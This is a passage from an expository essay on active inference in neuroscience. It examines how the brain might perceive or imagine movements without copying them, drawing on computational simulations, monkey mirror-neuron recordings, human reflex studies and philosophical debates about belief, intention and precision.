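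In the observation condition, the agent saw the same writing but received no proprioceptive signals from it, as if it were watching another agent. Proprioceptive errors had negligible weight, so the agent's predictions of how writing feels could neither move its arm nor conflict with the fact that the arm was still. Visual errors alone brought the six states into the right order.

Friston and Parr show that, during writing, the fourth state became strongly active when the finger made a downward stroke but not when it made an upward one. During observation, it responded to the same strokes after a slight delay. This delay is expected because the writer's state comes before the stroke and helps to produce it, whereas the watcher has to infer the state from the stroke. The same unit therefore helps to produce a movement during writing and to recognise it during observation. Friston and Parr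 compare it with mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

The simulation shows that one model can both produce a movement and predict someone else's, but the test was easy. The watcher already had the writer's model, including the six points and their order. Even with no input, its states would have gone through much the same sequence, so vision mainly had to keep them in step with the writer's. A real spectator sees the movement from a different angle, made by an arm of a different length, and may never have learned the skill. Other researchers have addressed parts of this problem. Proietti, Pezzulo and Tessari (2023), in *An active inference model of hierarchical action understanding, learning and imitation*, propose an account of how people acquire a repertoire of actions. Clark cites an experiment that deals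 with differences in viewpoint, in which a robot predicted another agent's movements by applying learned transformations to its model of itself.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers themselves changed the weight between the two conditions, so the agent never had to infer whether it was writing or watching.

### Why attenuation alone does not prevent copying

The earlier example of an arm on a spring shows which weights have to change. There, a person intended to move an arm from position 0 to position 1. Suppose instead that the person has no intention to move and sees someone else make a movement of size 1. This visual evidence has a precision of 1, as the intention did. The numbers are again invented.

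The model contains only one movement, and nothing in it records whose movement it is. Let $\mu$ be the size of the movement the watcher perceives, $s$ the distance the watcher's own arm moves, $P$ the ascending precision and $R$ the reflex gain. The arm stops where the reflex balances the spring, and the belief settles where the pull of the muscles' signals balances the pull of vision:

$$R(\mu - s) = s, \qquad P(\mu - s) = 1 - \mu$$

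Solving the two equations together gives

$$\mu = \frac{R+1}{R+1+P}, \qquad s = \frac{R}{R+1+P}$$

| Ascending precision $P$ | Reflex gain $R$ | Movement perceived | Movement copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 8% |
| 1 | 9 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 0% |

With a reflex gain of 9, the arm always copies nine tenths of the movement the watcher perceives. Lowering the ascending precision from 1 to 0.01 slightly increases the copying, because nothing then contradicts the belief in a movement. Raising it to 100 nearly stops the copying, but only because the watcher hardly perceives the friend's reach.

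Turning off the reflexes keeps the arm still. But if the ascending precision stays at 1, the watcher perceives only half the movement, because the eyes signal a movement of 1, the muscles signal 0, and the two signals have equal weight in the model. The watcher perceives the reach better while copying it, because the copying arm's signals agree with what the eyes see. To perceive the reach accurately and stay still, the watcher needs both the ascending precision and the weight on the reflexes to be low.

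Wiese reaches the same conclusion in a footnote that credits an anonymous referee. To make a movement, the brain has to attenuate the ascending errors that revise its beliefs. To watch a movement without copying it, the brain also has to attenuate the errors that activate the reflexes. This distinction is easy to miss in other accounts, such as when Shipp and colleagues write that proprioceptive errors can be turned on during action and off during observation. That is true of the errors that drive the reflexes, but the errors that revise beliefs should have little weight during both.

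Watching is therefore easier to model than acting. When one number set both the reflex gain and the ascending precision, the arm never got more than halfway to its target. One number is enough for watching, because both weights have to fall. If both are 0.01, the watcher perceives 99% of the movement and copies 1%.

The reflex gain also doesn't have to reach zero. With a gain of 0.1 and an ascending precision of 0.01, the arm makes about 9% of the observed movement. Lotze's billiards spectators, whose arms moved slightly with the player's, might have had a similar gain and precision.

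### Acting, observing, imagining and resting

Imagining a movement also requires the brain to predict it without carrying it out. The table below sets out what each situation requires.

| Situation | Why the brain predicts a movement | Ascending precision | Reflex gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | The person intends it | Low | High | The arm moves |
| Observing | The person sees someone else make it | Low | Low | The person perceives the movement but doesn't copy it |
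| Imagining | The person thinks of making it | Low | Low | The person imagines the movement but doesn't make it |
| Resting | It doesn't | High | Enough to hold a posture | The brain keeps track of a still arm |

According to Bradshaw and colleagues, low proprioceptive precision prevents the watcher from moving and also stops proprioceptive errors from revising the watcher's beliefs, while sights and sounds continue to update the model. Similarly, Friston and Frith's simulated songbird could listen to a song without joining in because the errors that could drive its vocal muscles had almost no weight.

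The problem is particularly sharp for imagined movement because, as Clark notes, thinking of an arm moving along a certain path is, in this theory, the way to make it move along that path. A person could then never consider an action before deciding on it. Clark's answer, which comes from Friston and colleagues, is that the brain enters the same high-level state that normally begins a reach but turns down some of the proprioceptive errors, so the arm stays still while the rest of the model runs as usual. A person at a crowded table could use this to find out that reaching for the salt would probably knock over a glass, and ask someone to pass the salt instead.

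A person can run several such simulations to compare possible actions and choose between them. Clark suggests that planning and deliberation could develop out of the control of movement in this way. This might also contribute to the experience of free will, because someone who has just simulated several actions may well feel able to carry out any of them.

Imagining a movement requires the brain to turn down more signals than watching one does, because vision doesn't support the prediction. According to *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation*, predictions run on their own when people imagine an action, but are continually checked against vision when they watch one. If someone imagines a reach while looking at their own motionless arm, what they see conflicts with the imagined movement, so the brain has to turn down vision as well as the bodily signals, or at least what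 it sees of the arm. In the illustration, a visual precision of 1 would halve the imagined reach even with both bodily weights low.

James instead thought that an imagined movement doesn't happen because the person also has in mind that the body isn't moving. In terms of the two weights, this means high ascending precision with the reflexes still active. In the first row of the numerical table, which shows this case, the arm barely moves, but the belief in the movement nearly disappears too. Low reflex gain therefore better explains how someone can vividly imagine a movement and keep still.

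The observer's case, in the last row of the table of situations, raises a difficulty. Reflex gain isn't zero at rest, which is why the leg of a person sitting quietly still kicks when a doctor taps the tendon. A spectator standing at a football match needs working leg reflexes to stay upright while predicting the feel of a player's run, which involves the same muscles. Gain high enough to hold the spectator up might also be high enough to make the spectator's legs start running. The brain would need either to control the gain more finely than muscle by muscle, or to keep the prediction of running from reaching the legs. In Shipp and colleagues' scheme, predictions about an observed action descend to the spinal cord, contrary to the second option, and a separate signal lowers the reflex gain there.

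People also act and observe at the same time. When a friend hands over a cup, the person taking it has to predict the friend's reach while making their own. The arm they reach with needs high reflex gain to move, so low gain can't keep it from copying the friend's reach. Friston and Frith accept a limit of this kind for conversation, where people mostly take turns, but two people passing a cup move at the same time. The person taking the cup must have separate predictions for the two arms, which a model that represents only one movement can't provide.

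A generative model that represented who was moving would solve this more directly. When a friend reached for something, it could predict seeing the friend's arm move while feeling one's own stay still. It would make no false proprioceptive prediction, so the weights wouldn't have to change. The model could still use the same knowledge of intentions and goals for self and other, and distinguish them only when predicting particular sensations. But it would need some way to identify who was moving.

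### Who sets the weights

The explanation in terms of weights also requires the brain to know who is moving. Clark writes that the brain should turn down proprioceptive errors given "some cues that inform me that I am watching another agent". He also quotes Friston and colleagues, who say that the choice between visual and proprioceptive information depends on "whether visual movement is caused by ourselves or others". In both statements, the brain apparently identifies who is moving before it sets the weights.

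This looks circular, because proponents also use the weights to explain how people know who is moving. Limanowski and colleagues suggest that a weakened bodily sensation is a cue that a movement is one's own. If the brain needs the weights to identify the agent and the agent to set the weights, it can't begin with either. The cue wouldn't separate acting from observing in any case, since ascending precision is low in both. (Limanowski and colleagues had another contrast in mind, between moving one's own arm and having someone else move it.)

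In 2013, Shipp and colleagues listed the origin of precision as an open question. They thought it might come from the exchange between predictions and errors, from dedicated cells in the sensory cortex, or from regulatory systems elsewhere in the brain. Limanowski and colleagues answer only in general terms that the brain has to infer precision, because a signal doesn't indicate its own reliability. This describes the task reasonably well but doesn't explain what evidence the brain uses to decide that an arm belongs to someone else.

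#### Context

The simplest evidence that the moving arm is the friend's is visual. It is attached to the friend's shoulder, in the friend's sleeve, on the far side of the table. The brain can recognise all this without using its model of reaching, so the inference isn't circular. Clark's cues are presumably of this kind.

If attribution works this way, misleading cues should cause unintended movements, and there is some evidence that they do. Limanowski and colleagues report that in the rubber hand illusion, the hidden real hand sometimes moves towards the fake one without the person intending it. They explain this as reflexes fulfilling a prediction based on the wrong hand. Context therefore seems able to resolve the circularity, but the difficult part is then recognising bodies, a separate process that the equations for movement don't describe.

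#### A movement that nobody feels

People sense their own movements through both vision and proprioception, but other people's only through vision. Limanowski and colleagues propose that newborns imitate because their representation of the body doesn't yet include this distinction. An older child or an adult could unconsciously infer that a hand they see moving but don't feel moving must be someone else's.

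A short calculation shows how this could work and where it runs into trouble. Suppose the brain compares two explanations for a moving hand. If the hand is the person's own, the muscles should signal a movement of 1. If it is someone else's, they should signal 0. They do signal 0. With bell-shaped noise of precision $P$, this favours the second explanation by a factor of

$$e^{P/2}$$

The factor is about 148 when $P$ is 10, which is overwhelming evidence, but only 1.6 when $P$ is 1. When $P$ is 0.01, the value that let the watcher perceive the movement accurately, the factor is 1.005, so the arm's stillness gives almost no information about whose hand is moving.

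The low ascending precision that observation requires therefore removes the evidence that the movement is someone else's. The brain could solve this by first identifying who is moving, then lowering the precision and keeping to its conclusion. This might work well enough, since the agent rarely changes partway through a movement. But the brain would have to start each observation with its bodily senses at full precision, and it would need some protection against copying the movement until it had identified the agent.

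#### Learning what to trust

The brain might instead learn from experience which weights suit which situations. Friston and Parr write that the brain bases its prediction of precision on the sum of squared prediction errors, so a signal that repeatedly differs from its prediction gets less weight. If the felt position during a well-practised reach is typically off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 and the estimated precision is its inverse, 100. When the same person watches someone else reach, the shared model predicts a felt movement of 1, but the muscles signal 0. The squared error is then 1, and the estimated precision falls a hundredfold to 1, without the brain having to identify who is moving.

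This lower estimate is accurate if it concerns how well the spectator's muscles signal the movement being watched, but too low if it concerns the spectator's own arm, which the muscles correctly signal is still. Wiese raises a similar issue about acting. Before a movement, the brain treats accurate signals from the body as unreliable. Wiese calls this a misrepresentation that is systematically useful because it makes action possible.

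A voluntary reach also begins with a large error, because the brain predicts a moving arm while the arm is still. This kind of learning would therefore lower the weight at the start of the person's own reach too. That is right for ascending precision, which has to be low for both acting and observing, but wrong for reflex gain, which has to be high for acting and low for observing. Because large errors occur in both situations, learning from them can't determine when reflex gain, the more important weight, should be high or low.

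#### A model with a signal for intention

Hierarchical Predictive Belief Update, a computer model that researchers at Bielefeld University published in 2018, directly addresses agency. It uses the same stored sequences of strokes to recognise handwritten digits and to write them. For training, one person wrote each digit ten times on a tablet.

Without a safeguard, the model would make any movement it predicted strongly enough. To prevent this, its designers added a signal for intention, which enters at the top of the model and strengthens the chosen digit. The simulated pen can move only when this signal has reached the lowest level, so without the signal the model observes a movement but doesn't copy it.

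The model also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that an observed movement is its own. It combines three kinds of evidence: whether the movement was intended, whether the strokes match the prediction, and whether they come at the predicted time. When the model wrote a digit and was shown the result, the estimate quickly rose high. In another run, the model wrote a 1 while the designers showed it a 3, and the estimate ended at only about 0.2. It stayed above zero, probably because the two digits begin with similar strokes.

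These estimates rely on sight rather than proprioception, so they avoid the loss of bodily evidence that occurs when ascending precision falls. However, the designers reported them only for runs in which the model was writing, not for the harder case for active inference, in which the model isn't writing and has to recognise that someone else is. The signal for intention, not the estimate, determines whether the pen may move. The designers switched that signal on themselves, which they acknowledge as a possible criticism.

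Their solution still suggests a way to reduce the problem. Acting and observing differ only in reflex gain. If the gain for new movements is normally low, the brain doesn't have to identify other people to avoid copying them. It only has to raise the gain when it intends to move, so a spectator who doesn't intend to move stays still by default. This removes most of the circularity, but it requires the brain to tell an intention from a perception. In active inference, an intention to reach is a prediction of how a reach will feel, and a spectator with the same generative model makes that prediction too, so something other than the prediction's content has to mark it as one to carry out.

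## Evidence on what stops an observed action from being copied

If active inference is right, the cortex of someone watching an action should send out two signals. One is a prediction that is much the same during acting and watching, and the other differs between them. Single-cell recordings in monkeys come closest to testing this. In people, researchers have mostly measured reflexes or looked for cases in which a prediction seems to have moved the body by accident.

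### Cells that project to the spinal cord

Mirror neurons were discovered in area F5 of the premotor cortex, but for years nobody knew whether any of them sent signals to the spinal cord. *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties* (Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues, 2009) answered this using electrodes in the pyramidal tract, the bundle of fibres that runs from the cortex to the spinal cord. A pulse in the tract travels backwards along each fibre to its cell, so a cell that responds after a fixed delay must send a fibre down the tract. The researchers identified 64 such cells in two macaques and recorded each one while the monkey picked up food and while it watched an experimenter pick up food between finger and thumb.

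While the monkeys watched, 14 of the cells fired faster and 17 slowed down or stopped. Of those 17, 14 fired faster when the monkey did the grasping itself. Electrodes in one monkey's arm and hand muscles showed that it sometimes moved slightly while watching. Leaving out those sessions hardly changed the proportions. Of the remaining 48 cells, 11 fired faster and 14 slowed down while the muscles were inactive.

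Area F5 supplies only about 4% of the fibres that run from the frontal lobe to the spinal cord, whereas the primary motor cortex supplies about half. Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in the primary motor cortex, again with two monkeys (*M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, 2013).

| Area | Cells recorded | Faster while watching | Slower while watching |
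|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex (F5) | 64 | 14 (22%) | 17 (27%) |
| Primary motor cortex | 132 | 38 (29%) | 27 (20%) |

(The counts for the primary motor cortex include only cells that also sped up during the monkey's own grasp.)

Even the cells in the primary motor cortex that sped up during observation did so less than during action. In the monkey that gripped the same object as the experimenter, these cells rose above their resting rate by 64% of their maximum during the monkey's own grip, but by only 17% while it watched. In the other monkey, the figures were 60% and 44%. The cells that slowed down during observation sped up during action. In the first monkey, they were 19% below the resting rate during observation and 47% above it during action, and in the second, 31% below and 63% above. Averaged over both kinds of cell, each fired about 45 fewer impulses per second during observation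 than during action.

In the premotor cortex, by contrast, the cells that sped up fired about as fast during watching as during acting. This comparison of the two areas, reported in *Corticospinal mirror neurons* (Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues, 2014), used only one monkey. An observed grasp thus seems to produce strong activity in the premotor cortex and much weaker activity in the cortex's main output to the spinal cord.

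The switch between acting and watching can also be quick. One cell in a monkey's primary motor cortex fired as the monkey watched the experimenter put food on the table. A second or two later, when the monkey pulled the food in with a rake, the cell fired about twice as fast. Two people passing a cup would need to switch between watching and acting at least this quickly.

### Precision, inhibition or a threshold

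In Shipp and colleagues' active inference account, the cells that fire faster during observation carry predictions of how the grasp would feel, and the cells that fire more slowly carry precision. When the monkey acts, the precision cells fire strongly and raise the gain of the spinal reflexes. When it watches, the predictions still reach the spinal cord, but the precision cells fire less, so the reflexes barely respond.

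These recordings match the theory closely, but Shipp and colleagues already had both sets when they proposed it. They also made two predictions that go beyond those data. The first is that area 3a, a strip of sensory cortex that receives signals from the muscles, should contain cells that slow down during observation. The second is that F5 should contain two separate groups of precision cells, one projecting to the primary motor cortex and the other to the parietal areas that process the sight of an action. The recordings from F5 and the primary motor cortex don't test either prediction, because they don't include area 3a, and a pulse in the pyramidal tract shows that a cell projects downwards but not which other parts of the cortex it reaches.

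The firing patterns alone can't identify a precision signal, because a cell that carried ordinary motor commands to the hand would also fire during a grasp and go quiet when the hand had to stay still. The weak response in the primary motor cortex also poses a problem for Shipp and colleagues' account. If lowered precision prevents copying, the prediction could remain at full strength, yet the cells that supposedly carry it fired much less during observation. A weaker prediction would itself reduce copying, so lowered precision would account for less of the reduction.

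Vigneswaran and colleagues explain their results without using the concept of precision. Motor neurons in the spinal cord need a certain amount of excitation before they fire, and the cortex may send too little during observation. The researchers tested 34 mirror cells for direct effects on hand muscles. Five had such effects, and two of those five fired more slowly during observation. The spinal cord has no obvious way to block the endings of such cells on motor neurons, so reducing the cells' firing could help prevent unwanted movement.

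A simple threshold isn't enough either, according to Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov's *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* (2020). They recorded 302 cells in two monkeys that grasped an object, watched an experimenter grasp it or kept still in response to a red light. Some cells that project to the spinal cord went quiet during the monkey's own movement, so less output doesn't always mean less movement. At the moment a hand left its resting place, the projecting cells in the primary motor cortex that fired faster during both grasping and watching had similar average activity whether the hand was the monkey's or the experimenter's.

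In the primary motor cortex, the pattern of activity across cells during watching resembled the pattern during deliberate stillness more than the pattern during action. For a precision grip, the projecting cells' activity during watching had an overlap of 0.32 with their activity during stillness and 0.05 with their activity during action, where 1 is complete overlap. In F5, by contrast, activity during watching and acting overlapped more than expected by chance. Jerjian and colleagues suggest that part of the motor cortex's activity during observation helps to withhold movement.

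That would fit a version of active inference in which the gain for new movements is low by default and rises only with an intention, but it would fit ordinary inhibition equally well. Kraskov and colleagues doubt that the cells they found suppress imitation in particular, because adult macaques rarely imitate and many of the cells also went quiet when the experimenter only mimed the grip or hid it inside a bowl. Perhaps the cells helped the monkey refrain from hand movements in general, such as grabbing the food.

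The problem of copying arises from the assumption that the brain represents observed and executed actions in the same way, and there is evidence against that assumption. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* (Pomper, Shams and colleagues, 2023) reports that most coding in F5 mirror neurons is not shared between the two, even though the cells respond to both. If the brain represents performed and observed grasps differently, the spinal cord might receive no prediction to fulfil during observation, and adjusting precision would be less necessary to prevent copying.

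### Reflexes in people who are watching

The H-reflex is the closest measurement to reflex gain in people. An electric pulse to the nerve fibres from the muscle spindles sets off the stretch reflex without any stretch, and the muscle twitches. *The role of attention in human motor resonance* explains that changes in the size of the twitch reflect the effect of descending signals on the excitability of the motor neurons, provided the pulse excites the same number of fibres each time and the person keeps still.

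In *Modulation of spinal excitability during observation of hand actions in humans*, Baldissera, Cavallari and colleagues (2001) measured this reflex in a finger-bending muscle while people watched a hand grasp objects on a screen. The reflex grew as the hand opened, shrank as it closed and recovered as it lifted the object. This muscle should work hardest when the hand closes, so the spinal cord seemed to do the opposite of what the observed action required. Baldissera and colleagues called this an "inverted mirror" and suggested that it prevents copying.

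Four years later, a group that included Baldissera undermined this interpretation. Montagna, Cerri and colleagues (2005), in *Excitability changes in human corticospinal projections to muscles moving hand and fingers*, found the same reflex pattern in five people, but also recorded their muscles while they made the grasp themselves. The 2001 paper had instead relied on published recordings of other people's grasps. The muscle whose reflex had seemed inverted was most active as the hand opened, which was also when its reflex had peaked during observation. Magnetic pulses to the motor cortex gave the same result for this muscle, and showed that a muscle that moves the index finger was most excitable as the observed hand closed. In each muscle tested, the changes during observation matched the way the observers themselves grasped.

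The H-reflex rose at the moments when the muscle would have been active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain simply turns reflex gain down during observation. A proponent could reply that the H-reflex mixes the two signals that the theory separates, so a descending prediction could excite the motor neurons even while precision is low. The electric pulse also bypasses the spindles, whose sensitivity helps set precision in the theory. This reply is reasonable, but it means the H-reflex can't support the precision account either.

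Other measurements suggest that excitation precedes inhibition. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* reports that watching an action made the observer's motor system more excitable at 200 milliseconds than at 300, and interprets the drop as suppression of copying. Where this suppression happens is unclear. Spinal cord activity in monkeys falls during observation, but *Balancing the excitability of M1 circuitry during movement observation without overt replication* concludes from the H-reflex studies that no one knows whether people have a similar spinal mechanism.

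People need working leg reflexes to walk. In *Observing a Movement Correction during Walking Affects Evoked Responses*, people walking on a treadmill watched another person step over an obstacle. The reflexes in their shins and calves changed as if they were stepping over it themselves, but they kept walking normally. Observing an action can therefore change the reflexes of a limb in use without changing its movement, so a general reduction in reflex gain can't be the whole explanation for why observed actions aren't copied.

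*Cortical inhibition and self attribution during action observation* used a version of the rubber hand illusion to make people attribute an observed action to themselves or to someone else. The researchers measured how long a magnetic pulse silenced an active muscle, which indicates how strongly the motor cortex is inhibited. Compared with watching a still hand, inhibition was stronger when the action seemed to be the observer's own and weaker when it seemed to be someone else's. The reverse would be more natural under the simplest version of the theory, in which the brain prevents copying by identifying another agent and then suppressing muscle activity. But cortical inhibition might not correspond to reflex gain in the spinal cord.

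### Forces toward a rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, the hidden hand drifts toward the fake one, which is the best evidence that a mistaken prediction can move the body. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* notes that people are unaware of the drift, which makes it less likely that they move on purpose to strengthen the illusion. The paper describes a 2021 experiment in which Pablo Lanillos and colleagues showed people a virtual hand and held their real hand in place, so that it could push but not move. People pushed toward the virtual hand. A model based on active inference produced similar forces. It combined sight and proprioception into one estimate of the hand's position, then acted to make the felt position match that estimate.

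The direction of the force helps distinguish active inference from conventional control. If a conventional controller is set to keep the hand where it started, and the illusion makes it estimate that the hand has moved toward the fake one, it should push the hand away from the fake one. Active inference predicts a push toward the fake hand. A conventional controller could produce the same push only if it treated the fake hand's position as the goal.

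The size of the force could also show whether the brain uses the same weight for proprioception when it estimates the hand's position and when it sets the strength of reflexes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fake hand is 10 cm from the real one and vision has a precision of 4. The averaging rule shifts the believed position toward the fake hand by 8 cm if proprioception has a precision of 1, and by 5 cm if it has a precision of 4. With a separate reflex gain fixed at 1, the forces are 8 and 5 units, so people with a larger shift push harder. But if proprioceptive precision also serves as the reflex gain, the forces are 8 and 20 units, so people with a larger shift push less.

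Tomohisa Asai found in 2015 that people with a larger shift pushed harder, though the correlation was weak. This fits two separate weights, but people may also differ in how much they trust vision, and greater trust would increase both the shift and the force whether or not the weights are separate. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions* treats the relationship as unresolved because the brain might instead remove the error by either changing the belief or moving the hand, in which case a larger shift should go with a smaller push.

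Watching a virtual hand move can also disrupt the timing of the real one. Limanowski and Friston (2020), in *Active inference under visuo-proprioceptive conflict*, asked people to open and close a hand while a virtual hand on a screen copied their movements half a second late. In some trials they had to match the real hand to a pulsing dot, and in others the virtual one. In a simulation of the task, giving more precision to the relevant sense improved the timing, and giving more to the other sense made it worse. People's performance and their reports of what they had attended to fitted this pattern. The result supports the claim that precision determines how much a seen movement affects one's own, although these people were already moving and controlled the virtual hand.

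### Interference and imitation

Watching someone else move can also disturb a person's own movement. People lift a finger faster while watching another finger rise, and more slowly and less accurately while watching one press down. Proietti and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulated tennis learner. The learner looks at one part of a teacher's body at a time, works out how the parts are arranged, and infers from a sequence of arrangements which shot the teacher is playing. To imitate the shot, it carries out the sequence to which it assigns the highest probability.

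The learner was less certain what to do next when it had to play a different shot from the one it had just watched, because the observed sequence still competed with the required one. A shared model can therefore explain interference, but it doesn't explain what normally prevents copying, since the learner imitated only when the task called for it. The simulation also leaves out muscles, so it has no reflex gain to lower.

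Speakers often drift toward the accent of a voice they are listening to, an effect called phonetic convergence. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that active inference could model this. Hearing someone else's vowels might change the listener's predictions of how those vowels should sound, and the listener's own speech would later fulfil the changed predictions. This copying would differ from the spectator's twitching arm because the reflexes would be working normally, but on predictions that another person had altered.

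Some patients copy other people's movements involuntarily, which suggests that something normally prevents copying but doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Learned links between seeing and doing

Interference can be explained without a generative model. *Learning to understand others' actions* (Press, Heyes and Kilner, 2010) describes an associative account in which people aren't born with mirror neurons. Cells that respond to the sight of an action are at first only weakly and haphazardly connected to cells that produce actions. Because people often see an action while making it, the connections between cells for the same action grow stronger, until the sight alone activates the motor cells.

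If experience creates the connections between seeing an action and doing it, different experience should produce different connections. Two experiments found this. In one, people practised moving their index finger when they saw a little finger move, and their little finger when they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, watching a little finger move activated the part of the motor cortex that controls the index finger. In the other, people practised lifting a foot when they saw a hand lift, and a hand when they saw a foot lift. Some of their premotor and parietal areas then responded more to the sight of feet, while the same areas responded more to hands in people who had trained with matching movements.

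On this account, people may usually not copy the actions they observe because the learned connections are too weak to make the motor neurons fire. This explanation doesn't require a change in precision. Press and colleagues treat the account as complementary to predictive coding. They argue that associative learning explains how the connections form, while predictive coding explains how the brain could use them to infer what other people intend.

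The retraining experiments could still test whether the same model recognises a little finger's movement and activates the observer's muscles. If it does, retraining should affect recognition as well. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok had argued that retrained people presumably don't mistake one finger for the other, so mirror neurons can't be the basis of understanding actions. Press and colleagues replied that nobody had tested this. If retraining left recognition unchanged, the connections that excite the muscles would probably be separate from the model that recognises the action.

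### Separating lowered precision from inhibition

Lowered precision and plain inhibition both predict that a spectator's arm will stay still, so an experiment has to disturb the arm to distinguish them. A motor could stretch a muscle in the spectator's arm by different amounts while they watch someone else reach. Lower reflex gain would shrink every response in proportion. Inhibition that raised the motor neurons' threshold would instead take roughly the same amount off each response. With invented numbers:

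| Size of stretch | Response while watching a still arm | With half the reflex gain | With a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 35 |

Separating the two explanations would require more than one size of stretch, because both predict a response of 5 to the smallest stretch. Participants would also have to keep the muscle slightly and steadily tense, since a reflex grows with the tension already in the muscle.

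Even a proportional reduction could come from an ordinary command to weaken the reflex, so the experiment should also measure perception. Active inference requires ascending precision to fall during observation as well. After each stretch, participants could report which way the motor had moved their arm. If the theory is right, their reports should be less accurate while they watch a reach than while they watch an equally absorbing movement that isn't made by a body. Inhibiting only the motor neurons would not change their accuracy.

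## Whether one prediction can serve as both belief and intention

Someone who reaches for a cup and someone who watches the reach can make the same prediction about how it feels. In active inference, precision determines both whether that prediction moves an arm and whether it counts as a belief or an intention. Philosophers say that beliefs and intentions differ in direction of fit, because only a belief should yield to evidence. Someone who believes the cup is full and finds it empty should change their mind, while someone who intends it to be full should fill it.

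Under the averaging rule, one prediction could serve as either a belief or an intention, depending on its precision. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is at the cup, 30 cm away, while sensory signals with a precision of 1 place it at 0. If the prediction has a precision of 0.01, the estimate drops to 0.3 cm, as a belief should when the evidence contradicts it. If the prediction has a precision of 100, the estimate stays at 29.7 cm and the reflexes have to remove the error by moving the hand, as an intention requires. If both precisions are 1, the estimate is 15 cm, which is neither where the hand is nor where the person wants it.

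Clark defends this simplification in *Beyond desire* (2020), arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions. In 2013, he had used the phrase "desert landscape" for this kind of view, in which the mind contains predictions but no separate goals, rewards or drives. Friston later adopted the phrase.

### Acting while watching oneself act

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. Adjusting precision doesn't help, they argue, because in these models giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. Making a prediction more effective as an intention therefore makes it less reliable as a belief. A person would have to stop perceiving their own action until it was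 complete, but people who reach for something they can see also monitor the reach and correct it if something unexpectedly disturbs it.

The objection holds for a model with one state, but most models have more, so an active inference agent can act and keep track of its movement at the same time. In the handwriting simulation, the agent estimated where its finger was and separately believed in an invisible target that drew the finger along. *Active inference unifies intentional and conflict-resolution imperatives of motor control* describes a simulated agent that correctly inferred its velocity while it carried out an intention, although it could wrongly infer that it was not moving when it moved only to resolve a conflict between its senses.

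Yon and colleagues could accept all this, because they allow that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may mix belief and desire, as long as others keep them apart. The invisible target is an example of such mixing in a model, because it is there to pull the finger along, much as a desire would.

People can also want what they don't expect. A runner may expect to finish last and still want to win. If wanting to win were just a very precise prediction of winning, the runner ought to be confident. Yon and colleagues give the examples of people with a drug addiction, who can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect.

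The clinical examples are less decisive than the runner, because a proponent could say that the person with an addiction makes two compatible predictions, that they will take the drug and that they won't enjoy it. But that reply fails for someone in a locked clinic who craves the drug and fully expects not to get it.

### A useful error about the senses

Even if some part of the brain tracks the real hand, the theory still requires the brain to discount accurate signals from the arm as a movement begins. Wiese argues that action therefore depends on a systematic misrepresentation, and classifies it using a scheme by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett. Some errors are tolerable flaws, such as a cheap watch losing ten seconds a day. Others are by-products of a useful feature, as when a convex rear-view mirror makes cars look farther away because it gives a wide view. In a third class, the error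 itself is useful. Parents who overrate their children may be better parents for it, and correcting the error would then remove the benefit. Wiese places the discounting of arm signals in this third class.

Wiese argues that the misrepresentation lies in the precision estimate, because before every movement the brain treats the body's signals as less reliable than they are. An accurate estimate would either prevent the movement or, if a more precise intention compensated for it, lead to the worse error of inferring an opposing force that doesn't exist, as in Brown and colleagues' simulation. The prediction that the arm is moving is also false when the brain makes it, but Wiese doesn't rely on this. The prediction soon comes true, and it may be more like a desire, which isn't mistaken just because it is unfulfilled, as when someone wants tea and has none.

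One reply is that a precision estimate is only a control setting, like the volume on a radio, and not a claim about the world. A person can ignore a fire alarm during a drill without believing that it is faulty. Wiese considers whether low precision is merely a switch, and answers that weakened signals still get through and affect how hard people think they are pressing. That rules out an on-off switch, but not a graded control such as volume.

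Better support for Wiese's conclusion comes from how precision works when a person isn't moving. When a hand is numb with cold, for example, the precision estimate should fall because the signals are less reliable. Since the estimate can be right about reliability, it can also be wrong. Still, the brain might use the same quantity for a different purpose during movement, and the equations don't settle which description is correct.

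People's confidence about where a limb is might settle whether the brain treats the sensory signals as unreliable or reduces their influence through a control setting. If it treats them as unreliable, their lower precision should leave people less sure of the limb's position as they begin to move it. A control setting could make the signals less influential without making people any less sure.

Evidence about noise can determine an estimate of precision, but a control setting has to depend on what the person is trying to do, which creates a problem for the theory. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, warn that this dependence can bring desire in "through the back door", or put a second agent inside the first to adjust its precision. "Humean" refers to the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs alone never motivate action.

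In a related objection, Clark asked Wiese how the optimised value can be a misrepresentation if attention consists in optimising precision. Wiese replies that a value can be the best one for acting without being accurate. That seems right, but "best for acting" already assumes that the agent has something to do.

### What a pure predictor could want

A creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could shut itself in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise it. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers this "dark room problem" serious. The usual answer is that animals have stubborn, optimistic expectations, such as a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37°C. An animal in the room would grow hungry and could remove the resulting error only by leaving to find food. Klein concludes that such proposals either fit the evidence poorly or require an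 impossible amount of computation.

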